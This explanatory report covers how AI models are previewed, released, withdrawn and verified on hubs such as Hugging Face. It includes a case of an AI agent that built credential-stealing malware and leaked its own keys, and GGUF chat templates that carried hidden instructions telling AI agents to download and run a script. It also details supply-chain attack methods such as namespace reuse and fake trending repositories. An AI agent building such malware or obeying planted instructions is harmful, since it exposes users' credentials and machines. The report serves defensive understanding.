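Casper and colleagues discuss other steps short of full release. A developer could let users run part of a model on their own machines and keep the rest on its servers, but the constant exchange of data between the two parts is slow, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. The developer could also tie the model to secure hardware, which few people have. Or it could release the weights in encrypted form and keep control of the inputs, but current methods handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, fewer than the 135 million in SmolLM2-135M.

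None of these stages shows what a determined attacker can do with the complete weights and no supervision. A developer has to attack its own model to find that out before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. As of their March 2026 survey, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported doing this before release.

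## What are hosted demos and preview models for, and how are they controlled?

Hosted demos and code-named previews let people try a model before its developer is ready to release the weights. Hugging Face hosts more than 2 million demo apps, according to its *Hub documentation*.

### The parts of a demo

Suppose the laboratory with the 7-billion-parameter model wants a public demo while its weights stay private. It creates a Space and writes a small app with a text box. When a visitor types a question, the app passes it to the model and displays the answer. The app needs an access token to load the weights from their private repository. Hugging Face's *Spaces Overview* and Hugging Face's *Spaces Changelog* explain who can see most of these parts:

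| Part | What it does | Who can see it in a public Space |
|---|---|---|
| App code | Runs the page and sends requests to the model | Everyone, and anyone can copy it |
| Variables | Hold ordinary settings, such as the model's name | Everyone |
| Secrets | Hold passwords and access tokens | Normally only the running app |
| Raw logs | Record what the app prints as it starts and runs | People with write access |
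| Weights | Produce the answers | People with access to the model's own repository |

Secrets can still leak. A static Space, which consists only of web pages, sends variables and secrets to the visitor's browser, where anyone can read them. Developers also sometimes type a password directly into the code. Hugging Face scans for this and warns the owner, but in a public Space other people may see the password first. Anyone with write access could also change the app to print its secrets in the logs.

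Until March 2026, Hugging Face offered only public and private Spaces, so making a demo public normally meant publishing its code too. Paying customers can now choose a "protected" Space, which keeps the code private while the app is public.

Hugging Face rebuilds and restarts a Space whenever someone uploads new code. If the code loads the model by name and not by hash, a restart can also bring in weights that nobody has reviewed.

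### Controls that a download doesn't allow

The publisher of a demo can limit how often each visitor uses it, filter questions and answers, keep logs, and shut the demo down. A limit of 20 requests an hour would spread an attacker's 1,000 attempts over 50 hours, unless the attacker opened more accounts. The publisher can learn from the logs what people ask, but the logs can also contain visitors' confidential text.

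The owner of a Space can pause it from the settings page, and it stays off until the owner restarts it. Pausing a public Space doesn't stop copies of it. A copy works as well as the original if the model weights are also public, but if the app needs a secret token to load a private model, the copy can't load it because the token isn't copied.

### The 2024 exposure of stored credentials

Secrets hidden from visitors are still stored on the host's computers. In May 2024 Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to its Spaces platform and suspected that the intruder had reached some users' secrets. The company didn't say how many users were affected, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face issues warning after detecting 'unauthorized access' to its Spaces platform*.

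According to its *Space secrets leak disclosure* (2024), Hugging Face responded by revoking a number of Hugging Face tokens stored in those secrets, emailing their owners, and advising users to replace any key or token. It also began managing the encryption keys for secrets through a dedicated service and improved its detection of leaked tokens. It abolished tokens that belonged to a whole organisation, which had made it harder to trace who did what, and made "fine-grained" tokens, which let their owners choose what each token can do, the default.

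That last change matters most for releases. If a demo's token can write to the laboratory's public repositories, a thief can use it to publish or replace a model. A token that can only read one model exposes only that model's weights. Hugging Face could revoke its own tokens, but only users could replace their keys for other companies' services.

### Galactica

Meta trained its language model Galactica on data that included 48 million scientific papers, and launched it with a public demo in November 2022. Meta advertised that Galactica could summarise research, solve maths problems and write encyclopedia articles. It took the demo down after three days, on 17 November, according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023).

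Visitors to the Galactica demo found that the model wrote fluent, authoritative and often wrong science, and sometimes offensive text. In The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, academics describe asking it about their own fields. It used the right jargon but mixed up related algorithms, an error that a reader would need to know the subject already to notice.

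The eight-person team had released a base model, which has learned to continue text but has had no further training to make it a reliable assistant. Ross Taylor, a member of the team, later said that they were overstretched and had put out the demo "without checks" (quoted in Willison, 2023). The page carried four warnings about false answers. The team had also hoped to collect scientists' questions for later training, but journalists came and asked about other subjects.

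Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president for AI research, told VentureBeat that people had "a product expectation" of Galactica, a research project. Meta had encouraged that expectation by advertising finished tasks above an open text box. ChatGPT also gave false answers when it appeared two weeks later, yet it became hugely popular, so false answers alone don't explain the reaction to Galactica. OpenAI had explained this weakness in its announcement and offered ChatGPT as a general chatbot rather than an authority on science, though the two models also differed in their training. If Galactica's team mainly wanted scientists' questions, a demo for a few hundred invited scientists would have served it better than a public one.

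When Meta closed the Galactica demo, it still offered the models to researchers who wanted to study them, according to the team's notice, reproduced in *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022). In February 2023, Meta made researchers apply to download LLaMA, and its chief scientist, Yann LeCun, gave the reaction to the Galactica demo as the reason.

### Gemma in AI Studio

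Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models, and in 2025 it also offered Gemma 3 in AI Studio, a website where developers try out models. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee complained that when someone asked Gemma whether she had been accused of rape, it invented allegations and links to fake news articles. On 31 October, Google announced that it had removed Gemma from AI Studio. Developers could still use Gemma through an API, according to VentureBeat's *Developers beware*.

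Google said that it had never intended Gemma for consumers, and that non-developers had been asking it factual questions. AI Studio required users to attest that they were developers, but this evidently didn't keep everyone else out, because a page with a text box attracts people who want answers.

Senator Marsha Blackburn replied on 21 November that the removal had not contained the problem, because developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications. More than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma, according to her office's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025). She also pointed out that Gemini, Google's consumer model, didn't invent allegations when asked the same question, and concluded that Google could have prevented Gemma's false answers.

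She was right that the weights could not be recalled. Her comparison with Gemini is less convincing, because a consumer service can rely on filters and web searches that don't come with downloaded weights. Removing Gemma from AI Studio did fit the problem Google described, because someone who writes software to reach a model is more likely to know that its answers can be made up than someone who finds it on a web page. But the removal couldn't protect the senator from false statements in other companies' applications.

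A sudden withdrawal also hurts legitimate users. Google didn't tell VentureBeat whether developers' Gemma projects in AI Studio would be saved. Google still offers open-weight models there, though, and in *Gemma 4* it invites developers to try the next generation.

### Code names on a comparison site

On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Developers can enter unreleased models under code names. Visitors can't favour a familiar brand because the names are hidden, and the developer gets public feedback before it commits to a version.

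Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also used to rank players in games and sports. On Arena's scale, a model with score A should beat a model with score B with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)). A model with a 17-point lead should therefore win about 52% of votes, and one with a 100-point lead about 64%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined how developers used private tests on the site. The researchers combined records of about 2 million votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected a random sample of contests from January to March 2025 and traced the code-named models in it to their makers. Meta had 27 private variants on the main site shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had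 10 on the main site, and academic laboratories had none. The researchers acknowledge that several of them work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

A developer that tests many variants and publishes only the best score benefits from luck as well as quality. To measure this, the researchers entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

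Arena correctly objected that the identical copies' scores were within the margin of error, about 20 points either way. But a developer with many entries can take advantage of that error. With margins that wide, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average.

Arena itself estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as people vote on the released model. The two figures are compatible, since more votes mean smaller errors. The paper's simulations are less helpful, because it reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena pointed out that such results depend on how much variation the researchers assume.

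New votes remove the effect of luck, but the developer still benefits from choosing among variants if they really differ, because it learns which one Arena's visitors prefer and releases that one. Arena considers this good because it helps developers find their best models. Willison complained that an earlier reply from the site had skipped over the main point, that companies could quietly drop dozens of lower scores.

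Developers also collect data from private variants. When Cohere ran three variants instead of one, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues then trained models on mixes with different shares of Arena data. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so the result may not apply to votes by people.

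Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score permanently and to cap private tests, for example at three variants at a time. Arena says its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024 and that any provider may test several of them if there is capacity. It promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes.

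Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the leaderboard in April 2025, but the ranked version was "optimized for conversationality" and differed from the one available to users, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. Votes on one set of weights are weak evidence about another, even if their names are similar. Votes also measure which answers people like, and a visitor may well prefer a confident wrong answer or a helpful reply to a dangerous question.

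### The anonymous models of 2026

OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models through one API, runs a "stealth" programme for free anonymous previews. At least six models from the programme have since been identified:

| Code name | Listed in 2026 | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pony Alpha | February | GLM-5 | Z.ai |
| Hunter Alpha | March | MiMo-V2-Pro | Xiaomi |
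| Elephant Alpha | April | Ling-2.6-flash | Ant's Inclusion AI |
| Ox Alpha | 20 August | GLM-5.3-Flash | Z.ai |
| Union Alpha | 16 September | Pareto | Unbiased |
| Space Bunny Alpha | 23 September | M3.1 Flash | MiniMax |

The first three identifications come from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, in *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026). The fourth is from OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha*, and the last two are from a copy of OpenRouter's *Stealth* listing. 极客公园 sees the previews largely as marketing, because foreign developers may ignore a new model from a Chinese company they barely know, but many will try a free and mysterious one.

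Ox Alpha shows how little users may know about a preview model. The coding tool OpenCode advertised capacity for 100 trillion tokens a day. A developer ran nine technical probes on the model, and the results of six matched Z.ai's GLM-5.3. However, Constantin (2026), in *A free AI model is winning over developers*, reported that another analysis pointed to Microsoft. Who made the model mattered to some businesses because the US government had put Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, on a trade blacklist in January 2025.

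Users also received conflicting information about their data. OpenRouter's page for the model said that the provider kept prompts and answers but didn't train on them, while its general terms for anonymous previews allowed training. *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (Riley, 2026) reports that OpenCode promised that the provider kept nothing. A programmer who pasted in an employer's source code couldn't tell which terms applied or who the provider was.

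OpenRouter's *Stealth Program End User License Agreement* (2026), updated on 14 September, now links training to what each model's listing discloses. It describes free access as an exchange for users' content. OpenRouter or the developer can withdraw a model at any time without notice.

The agreement doesn't require a safety review before a model is listed. The public descriptions of Ox Alpha and Union Alpha cover their abilities, price and handling of data, but don't mention safety tests. AI前线's *神秘模型 Union Alpha 突袭* reported that Union Alpha was released without benchmark results or information about its training. Its developer may have tested it privately, but users had no way to check. OpenAI, by contrast, identified itself as the developer of the GPT-5.6 Sol preview and described the safeguards.

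Outsiders can't easily make up for the missing review. OpenRouter's agreement forbids users from bypassing a model's safety measures or publishing confidential technical information about its performance. A researcher who tests whether an anonymous model will help with a cyberattack and then reports the result could lose access.

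## What happens when a model is published by mistake or before its review is done?

A developer can't switch off published weights the way it can switch off a preview. Microsoft had this problem in April 2024 with WizardLM-2, a family of language models.

### Microsoft's withdrawal of WizardLM-2

On 15 April 2024 a team at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing, posting as WizardLM, announced three models in *Introducing WizardLM-2!* and linked to the weights of the largest and the smallest. The team promised the third within days. The largest had 141 billion parameters and was derived from Mixtral-8x22B, which Mistral AI had published the week before.

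Microsoft removed the weights within hours. The next day the team apologised on X, saying it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which checks whether a model produces insults, threats and other offensive text. The researchers said they hadn't released a model for months and were unfamiliar with the new release process (Android Authority, *Microsoft's oops moment*, 2024).

By the time Microsoft deleted the models, several people had downloaded them and uploaded them again to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. At two bytes per parameter, the largest model takes up about 282 gigabytes, which can be downloaded in under 40 minutes at one gigabit per second. The smallest, with 7 billion parameters, takes about two minutes. When a model attracts this much attention, even withdrawing it within an hour would probably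 not prevent people from copying it.

The missing test was part of a larger approval process. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024) summarises a report by the news site The Information, in which a Microsoft employee said that the company's Deployment Safety Board had to approve every model before publication. The board tests whether a model can carry out harmful tasks, such as creating violent or disturbing content.

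Microsoft (2023) described the board as a joint body with OpenAI that dated from 2021 and had reviewed GPT-4. Development teams prepared documents for it on how they had measured and managed a model's risks. In that account, though, the board reviewed a model only if its capabilities reached certain thresholds. The rule may have become broader by 2024, or the employee may have described it loosely.

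It isn't known whether the researchers never went to the board or went with one test missing, and Microsoft declined to comment to 404 Media. The researchers did know that the rules had changed. In the card for an older model, WizardLM-13B, the WizardLM team mentions "clear changes" in the organisation's policy on open-sourcing its code, data and models, and says that lawyers were still reviewing the training data.

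### What later tests of the copies found

OctoAI, a company that ran open models for its customers, put a copy of the largest model online and had a testing firm called Vijil check it for toxicity. Vijil used 9,900 prompts in nine categories, and software judged the answers. These are some of the pass rates, in per cent:

| Category | WizardLM-2 8x22B | Its base model, Mixtral-8x22B | Mixtral 8x7B Instruct |
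|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 96.5 | 75.6 | 95.4 |
| Severe toxicity | 97.4 | 79.8 | 96.8 |
| Threats | 100 | 96.6 | 100 |
| Adversarial attacks | 96.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Average of all nine | 98.3 | 89.5 | 98.5 |

The last average, 98.5 for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, is the mean of the nine category scores OctoAI lists for that model, but OctoAI gives its overall score as 92.93. By these averages, WizardLM-2 was much less toxic than its base model and about level with an ordinary instruction-following model. WizardLM-2 failed 2 of the 50 adversarial prompts and the other models failed none, but 50 prompts are too few for that difference to mean much.

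These results suggest that the missing test would probably not have stopped the release. But Microsoft may have used a stricter test, and OctoAI had an interest in a good score because it was offering the model to customers. A toxicity test also doesn't measure whether a model can help with, for example, a cyberattack.

The team promised to finish the toxicity test quickly and then re-release the models, according to Teiss' *Microsoft pulls WizardLM-2 AI model due to missed toxicity testing*. No official re-release seems to have followed. In 2026 people could still download the largest model from alpindale's re-upload, *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, which had 9,808 downloads in one month. Its model card repeats Microsoft's announcement but doesn't mention the missed test.

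### The early sighting of gpt-oss

A few days before OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, developers shared screenshots of Hugging Face repositories with names such as "yofo-deepcurrent/gpt-oss-120b" and "yofo-wildflower/gpt-oss-20b". OpenAI staff were members of the accounts, and the repositories soon disappeared, according to TAO Daily's *Leak suggests OpenAI’s open-source AI model release is imminent*. A configuration file that also circulated described a model with 128 "experts", separate parts of the network, of which only four process any one token.

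Hugging Face's *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025) confirmed on launch day that the leaked names and general design were right. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* includes a sample prompt in which a user tells the model that details about it "have leaked onto the internet" and asks how many experts it has per layer.

None of this establishes that the weights became public. Nobody can run a model with a configuration file alone. It is also unclear whether the repositories held the final files, and whether OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had by then reached the favourable conclusion recorded in *gpt-oss*.

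Outsiders also don't know whether anyone at OpenAI made a mistake. In *OpenAI Leaks 120B Open Model on Hugging Face*, a discussion skadamat started on the forum Hacker News, commenters suggested ineptitude, a deliberate teaser, and a tip from somebody under a confidentiality agreement, but they had no evidence for any of these. If only names and a configuration file got out, OpenAI lost little more than the element of surprise.

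### Credentials published by mistake

Leaked passwords and access keys can do more damage than a model name revealed early, and they are easy to publish by accident because programs often collect them automatically. A case from November 2026 involved a criminal's keys, but a laboratory could expose its own in much the same way.

On 24 November a new Hugging Face account published what looked like a small language model. The files contained a credential-stealing program built by an AI agent, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The configuration file pointed to this program, so if someone loaded the model and allowed it to run custom code, the program would start stealing credentials before any weights loaded.

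The program ran on the agent's own machine fourteen seconds after the upload. It collected the credentials it found there, including the agent's API key and a database password, and posted them to Hugging Face. Hugging Face disabled the account's 13 repositories the same day. The security company JFrog investigated and found no sign of other victims.

Anyone who had already read the key or the password could still use it after the repositories were disabled, unless it had been cancelled. A laboratory in this position should cancel its key first, then clean up the repository, and then check the records of whatever the key opened to see whether a stranger used it.

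### What a publisher can still do about weights

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the publisher can't disable those copies the way it could cancel a leaked key. Removing the official repository stops new downloads from the address that most people know, which keeps the model from some casual users. But removal can also attract attention. OctoAI noticed a surge of interest in WizardLM-2 after its withdrawal, as Reddit users asked for a model they presumed was toxic. Under the original announcement, some commenters accused Hugging Face of censorship, until another suggested that the decision was probably Microsoft's.

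The publisher can then ask the hub to remove copies, but needs a reason that the hub will accept. Meta could object when other people shared LLaMA because it had offered the model on restrictive terms. Microsoft had less basis to object to copies of the two published WizardLM-2 models, because it had announced them under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows redistribution. The hub can find exact copies by their hashes, but not compressed or retrained versions.

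When Hugging Face received a takedown request for Stable Diffusion 1.5, it left the model up and wrote in a discussion titled *Legal issue(s)* that it was waiting for a formal legal request. In the meantime, it flagged the repository as having potentially disputed rights and asked the two companies involved, Runway and Stability AI, to comment in public.

Removing a model from one hub doesn't keep it off others. Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, deleted at least 50,000 models, many of which imitated real people. Users then moved thousands of Civitai models of real people to Hugging Face, some using software that uploads them in batches, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Hugging Face's removals can also be inconsistent. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the site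 took down one model that its makers marketed for cyberattacks, while many others without safeguards remained.

A corrected version helps only people who hear about it and want it. If WizardLM-2 had passed its delayed test, Microsoft could have restored the same files and published their hashes so that people could check their copies. Without an official version, users have to trust whoever uploaded the copy.

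Two other Microsoft withdrawals show how weak that trust can be. Microsoft's *Mage* dates the release of Mage-Flow, a set of image generators for research, to 22 July 2026. The company removed at least one of them from Hugging Face around the end of that month. It also removed Lens, another research model, whose release The Decoder had covered in *Microsoft Research's Lens proves detailed captions matter more than raw scale*. Microsoft doesn't appear to have given a reason for either removal, so they may have had nothing to do with a mistake or a safety problem.

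M-vdBerg's *Mage-Flow* card offers a copy of Microsoft's model, lists the file hashes, and warns that re-hosting adds no safety review. But the template entry for the hash of Microsoft's original revision is still blank, so the file hashes show only whether the copy has changed since M-vdBerg listed them.

SceneWorks rebuilt the faster version of Lens from a copy by another group, Comfy-Org, and compared the weights with that copy (*Lens-Turbo*). For the slower version, SceneWorks' *Lens (base)* reports that the names of the groups of weights match those the software requires. This shows that the files fit the design, but not that the weights are Microsoft's. Both copies may well be genuine, and a list of hashes for the original files would have made it possible to check in seconds.

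### The cost to people who relied on the model

Withdrawing a model also breaks other people's work. Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, the day before LAION released its cleaned dataset. Thiel had called for withdrawing models that could still produce child abuse images, and IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) raised the possibility that Runway removed the model for this reason. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models and code that nobody was actively maintaining, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

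Many programs fetched the model by its address, "runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5", and could no longer find it. In *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 " taken down*, muhammad-mujtaba-ai told users of a project that depended on the model to use something else. aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, thought the page was missing because of a problem with the licence agreement and asked Hugging Face to restore access. Another user replied with the address of a copy.

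That copy is hosted by *SD v1.5 community*, a Hugging Face account with one member, and its listing has shown 2.36 million downloads. If Runway wanted to stop people from using the model, it largely failed. Developers had to change their code, but people who wanted to make abuse images could use the copy as easily as anyone else.

Microsoft's WizardLM-2 pages were public too briefly for many projects to depend on them. Later projects depend on copies of the model. Five demos on Hugging Face use alpindale's copy, and any that hadn't saved their own would stop working if alpindale deleted it.

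Users can protect themselves against a model's deletion by keeping its files. When several of Meta's models temporarily disappeared from Hugging Face, a user in the forum thread *Page 404 for huggingface.co/facebook/bart-large-mnli* found that old code failed online but still worked offline, apparently because it used weights already on the computer. Loading a model by its hash does not protect against deletion.

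### Controls that might have prevented these mistakes

Apart from the WizardLM team's apology, the organisations involved have explained little about what went wrong, so the following is inference.

Microsoft's researchers forgot the toxicity test because the release process was new to them, and they were still able to publish. A better checklist might have reminded them. It would have been more reliable to allow publishing only through a separate account, and only for models with a recorded toxicity result. Microsoft would have needed the same restriction on GitHub, where the team also published.

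If somebody made the gpt-oss repositories public by accident, a "Private only" setting could have prevented it. If somebody with access to private repositories took the screenshots, OpenAI could only have given fewer people access or used less revealing names. The accounts had code names, but the repositories were called "gpt-oss-120b" and "gpt-oss-20b".

The malware exposed real keys because it ran on a machine that held them. A laboratory that tests an unfamiliar model or a new upload program can use an isolated machine with temporary credentials that give access to nothing important. It can also scan files for secrets before uploading them instead of waiting for the hub's scan.

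Runway could have spared its users some trouble by announcing a removal date and keeping the model card at the old address when it deleted the weight files. The card could have given the reason for the removal, listed the hashes of the weights, and suggested a replacement.

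## Can a user tell a reviewed release from everything else on a hub?

A user can't identify a reviewed release from the hub's pages alone. Hugging Face displays an account name, a model card, popularity figures and scan results with each model, but it has no mark to confirm that anyone reviewed the model before release. A user can sometimes establish who published the files and whether they have changed since, but has to trust the publisher about the rest.

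### What each signal proves

| Signal | Who or what produces it | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Account name | Whoever registered the name | The uploader has access to an account with that name |
| "Verified" badge | Hugging Face | The organisation is who it claims to be |
| Model card | The publisher | Nothing by itself, since anyone can copy one |
| Download count | The hub's servers | Software requested certain files that many times |
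| Likes | Other accounts | That many accounts clicked a button |
| Scan result | Antivirus programs and similar tools | The tools found nothing they recognise as dangerous |

The badge is the strongest of these, but an account without one may or may not belong to the company it is named after. In the forum thread *Organization Verification*, Hugging Face's staff discussed an account called "jina-ai" that seemed to belong to the company Jina AI but that they had never verified. They suggested opening a new account and applying for the badge, or asking the owner of the existing account to hand it over.

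Download counts are easy to misread. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the hub counts requests for certain small files, by default the configuration file, so that downloading a model split into many pieces isn't counted many times. A request for details about the file, without its contents, also counts as a download. A program can therefore add thousands of downloads to the count without fetching any weights.

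### The false OpenAI release

In May 2026 an account named "Open-OSS" exploited almost all of these signals with a repository called "privacy-filter", which imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the repository copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation. The main difference was an instruction to run a script after downloading the repository. On Windows, that script fetched a program that stole saved passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

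The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 recorded downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, a security company, considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. The download count averages just under four requests a second, which one ordinary computer could make. Nobody has published how many people ran the script.

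HiddenLayer also found a nearly identical script in six repositories under another account, all uploaded on 24 April, almost two weeks earlier. Hugging Face removed the fake Privacy Filter after HiddenLayer reported it.

The password-stealing program was never in the repository. The script looked up its next command on a public text-sharing site, so the attacker could change what the script did without touching the files on the hub. A scanner that checks only the uploaded files for known malware would have found little, though a person who read the script could have seen that it contacted an outside site. The easiest check would have been to follow the link to the model from OpenAI's own website, which would not have led to "Open-OSS".

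### Taking over an abandoned account name

A user who has the right name for a model can still get the wrong files. Programs usually fetch a model by its account name and model name, and when an organisation deleted its account, Hugging Face made the account name available again. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025), who work at the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that a stranger could register the old account name, create a model with the same model name, and have other people's programs fetch the new files.

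Reuse of a deleted account's name was more dangerous if the account's models had first been moved elsewhere. When one company bought another and moved its models to a new account, Hugging Face redirected requests from the old address, so programs kept working and developers had no reason to update their code. If the company then deleted the old account and a stranger registered its name, the redirection ended and programs fetched the stranger's model without interruption. Had the models been deleted with the account, programs would have failed until the stranger replaced them, and their owners might have noticed.

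Saraf and Balassiano tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two commercial services that offer models from Hugging Face. On each service, they found models whose original accounts no longer existed, registered one of the account names, and uploaded a model containing code. When they deployed the model, the code gave them remote access to the computing environment that ran it. They then removed the code. They also found thousands of open-source projects on GitHub that referred to names anyone could claim, and some vulnerable models on Kaggle.

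Google now searches daily for models whose accounts have disappeared and blocks their deployment. Saraf and Balassiano wrote in September 2025 that the underlying risk remained. To protect themselves, users can load a model by its revision hash, since a stranger's repository won't contain that revision, or keep a checked copy on their own systems. A publisher can help by keeping its old account open, even if it's empty.

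### How model signing works

A revision hash helps only if the user got it from someone trustworthy. Cryptographic signing ties the files to a publisher's identity instead. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group known as OpenSSF, published a common format for this in 2025. It works as follows:

1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the release, such as the weights, the configuration and the files that cut text into tokens. It lists each hash beside the file's name.
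2. The publisher signs the list with a private key, a secret number that only it holds. This produces a code that anyone can check with a matching public key, but that nobody can feasibly forge without the private one.
3. The publisher posts the signature next to the model as a separate file, so the model's own files stay as they were.
4. After downloading, the user's software checks the signature, computes the hashes again and compares them with the signed list. According to PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, the page for the official signing program, the software does this in that order.

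If an attacker changes one weight, the hash of the file containing it changes and the comparison fails. To pass it, the attacker would need a different file with the same SHA-256 hash, which would take around 2^256 attempts, or about 10^77. One signature covers the whole list, so an attacker can't combine new weights with an old configuration file that the publisher also signed. The attacker can still offer a complete older release, whose signature remains valid even if the publisher has since withdrawn the model.

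The user also needs to know whose signature to expect. The person behind the false Privacy Filter could have signed it with their own key, and the signature would have been valid. IBM's *Signature verification* therefore tells users of its Granite models to check that the signature belongs to a particular IBM email address. Publishers who don't want to look after a long-term key can use Sigstore, a free service that issues a certificate linking the signature to an identity such as an email address. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the service also records the signature in a public log, where the real owner of the address could notice a signature they hadn't made.

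Only some publishers sign their models. Nvidia signs every version of its own models in NGC, its software catalogue. IBM signs its Granite models but still calls signing an experimental feature. Google's Kaggle has worked with OpenSSF on a prototype that signs models automatically during upload. Automatic signing would save publishers effort, but someone who broke into a publisher's account might get a signature as easily as the publisher does.

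On Hugging Face, publishers can sign individual changes to a repository with a key. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* says that such a signature guarantees where a file came from but not that the file is safe.

### What a signature doesn't settle

Users can't tell from a signature whether anybody reviewed the files. The WizardLM team could have signed WizardLM-2 when it published the model without the toxicity test. Users would then have known for certain that the weights came from Microsoft's researchers, but the test would still have been missing. Signatures would have been more useful after the withdrawal, for checking the copies in circulation.

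Publishers could also sign a statement about the review. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) describes three levels of signing. The first covers the files, the second records which models and data a model was made from, and the third adds signed statements that software can check against an organisation's policies. A laboratory could use the third level to state that a named reviewer approved a particular list of hashes on a particular date. A company that downloads models could then refuse any without such a statement. It would still have to trust that the laboratory was honest and the review was good, but the laboratory couldn't later deny its claim.

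Signatures also do little to show whether a supposed leak is real. In November 2026 somebody uploaded a model called "Numbat" and presented it as an Anthropic checkpoint, and its origin remains in dispute. A stolen or accidentally published checkpoint would normally lack its developer's signature, so a missing signature is weak evidence either way. Outsiders can compare the model's answers with those of the company's hosted models, but an unrelated model trained on the company's output could give similar answers. The company can compare the weights with its own records, though it may not want to publish the result.

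### What the hub scans for

Hugging Face runs several automatic checks on uploaded files, mostly for malware. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* says that the open-source antivirus program ClamAV scans every file each time someone changes a repository. A file has no badge until its scan finishes, which can take a few minutes. If ClamAV considers a file unsafe, visitors see a warning and Hugging Face advises the owner to remove the file.

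ClamAV doesn't catch harmful code in older "pickle" files. For those, Hugging Face lists the outside functions a file would call and highlights suspicious ones, without running the file. Hugging Face warns that this method isn't foolproof and that users remain responsible for checking what they download. It also displays results from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. Cisco has adapted ClamAV to look for threats in AI models.

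Scanning tools don't always agree. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* notes that Hugging Face may label a model dangerous when JFrog doesn't, and vice versa. One tool may flag any file that contains code, while another analyzes what the code does, since it may be there for a legitimate reason. By May 2026, Protect AI had examined more than 4 million models and reported about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them (about 1.3%), according to The Next Web (2026). Many of the suspicious issues are probably harmless.

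Scanners also miss real attacks. Five hours after an AI agent published its credential-stealing model on 24 November, the same account published a second one under a new name. This model contained no weights, and ThreatRoundup reports that the hub gave no warning about it.

### Five malicious models in 3.27 million

Two days later, a security researcher searched all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the hub for a newer kind of attack and found five malicious ones (Düzgün, 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*). All five used GGUF, a format that packs a model into a single file for use on personal computers. About 226,000 repositories on the hub contain GGUF files, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026).

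The attacks relied on the chat template, a small program stored with a model that arranges a conversation into the text the model reads. Users don't normally see that text, so an attacker can hide instructions in it. Three of the models, all from one account, had templates with instructions for AI agents to download and run a script. The other two, from a second account, had a Windows program for controlling someone's computer hidden after the weights, where the software running the model ignores it. Their template made the model begin each answer with a command that, if the user ran it, would unpack and start the program.

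The second account uploaded its models on 22 and 24 November but didn't add the command until 26 November. Someone who inspected the template on the 25th and downloaded the model again by name on the 27th would have received a version they hadn't checked. In Düzgün's tests, antivirus programs and pickle scanners didn't flag the files.

The report's title overstates the harm. The five models had 2,428 recorded downloads on 27 November, but that figure doesn't show how many people downloaded them, and downloading a model didn't infect anyone by itself. People who downloaded the two Windows models before 26 November received the hidden program without the command to start it. Hugging Face soon disabled all five repositories. On 29 November, the German site KIberblick found a file with the same hash as one of the models still available on Ollama, another source of models for personal computers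 (*Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, 2026).

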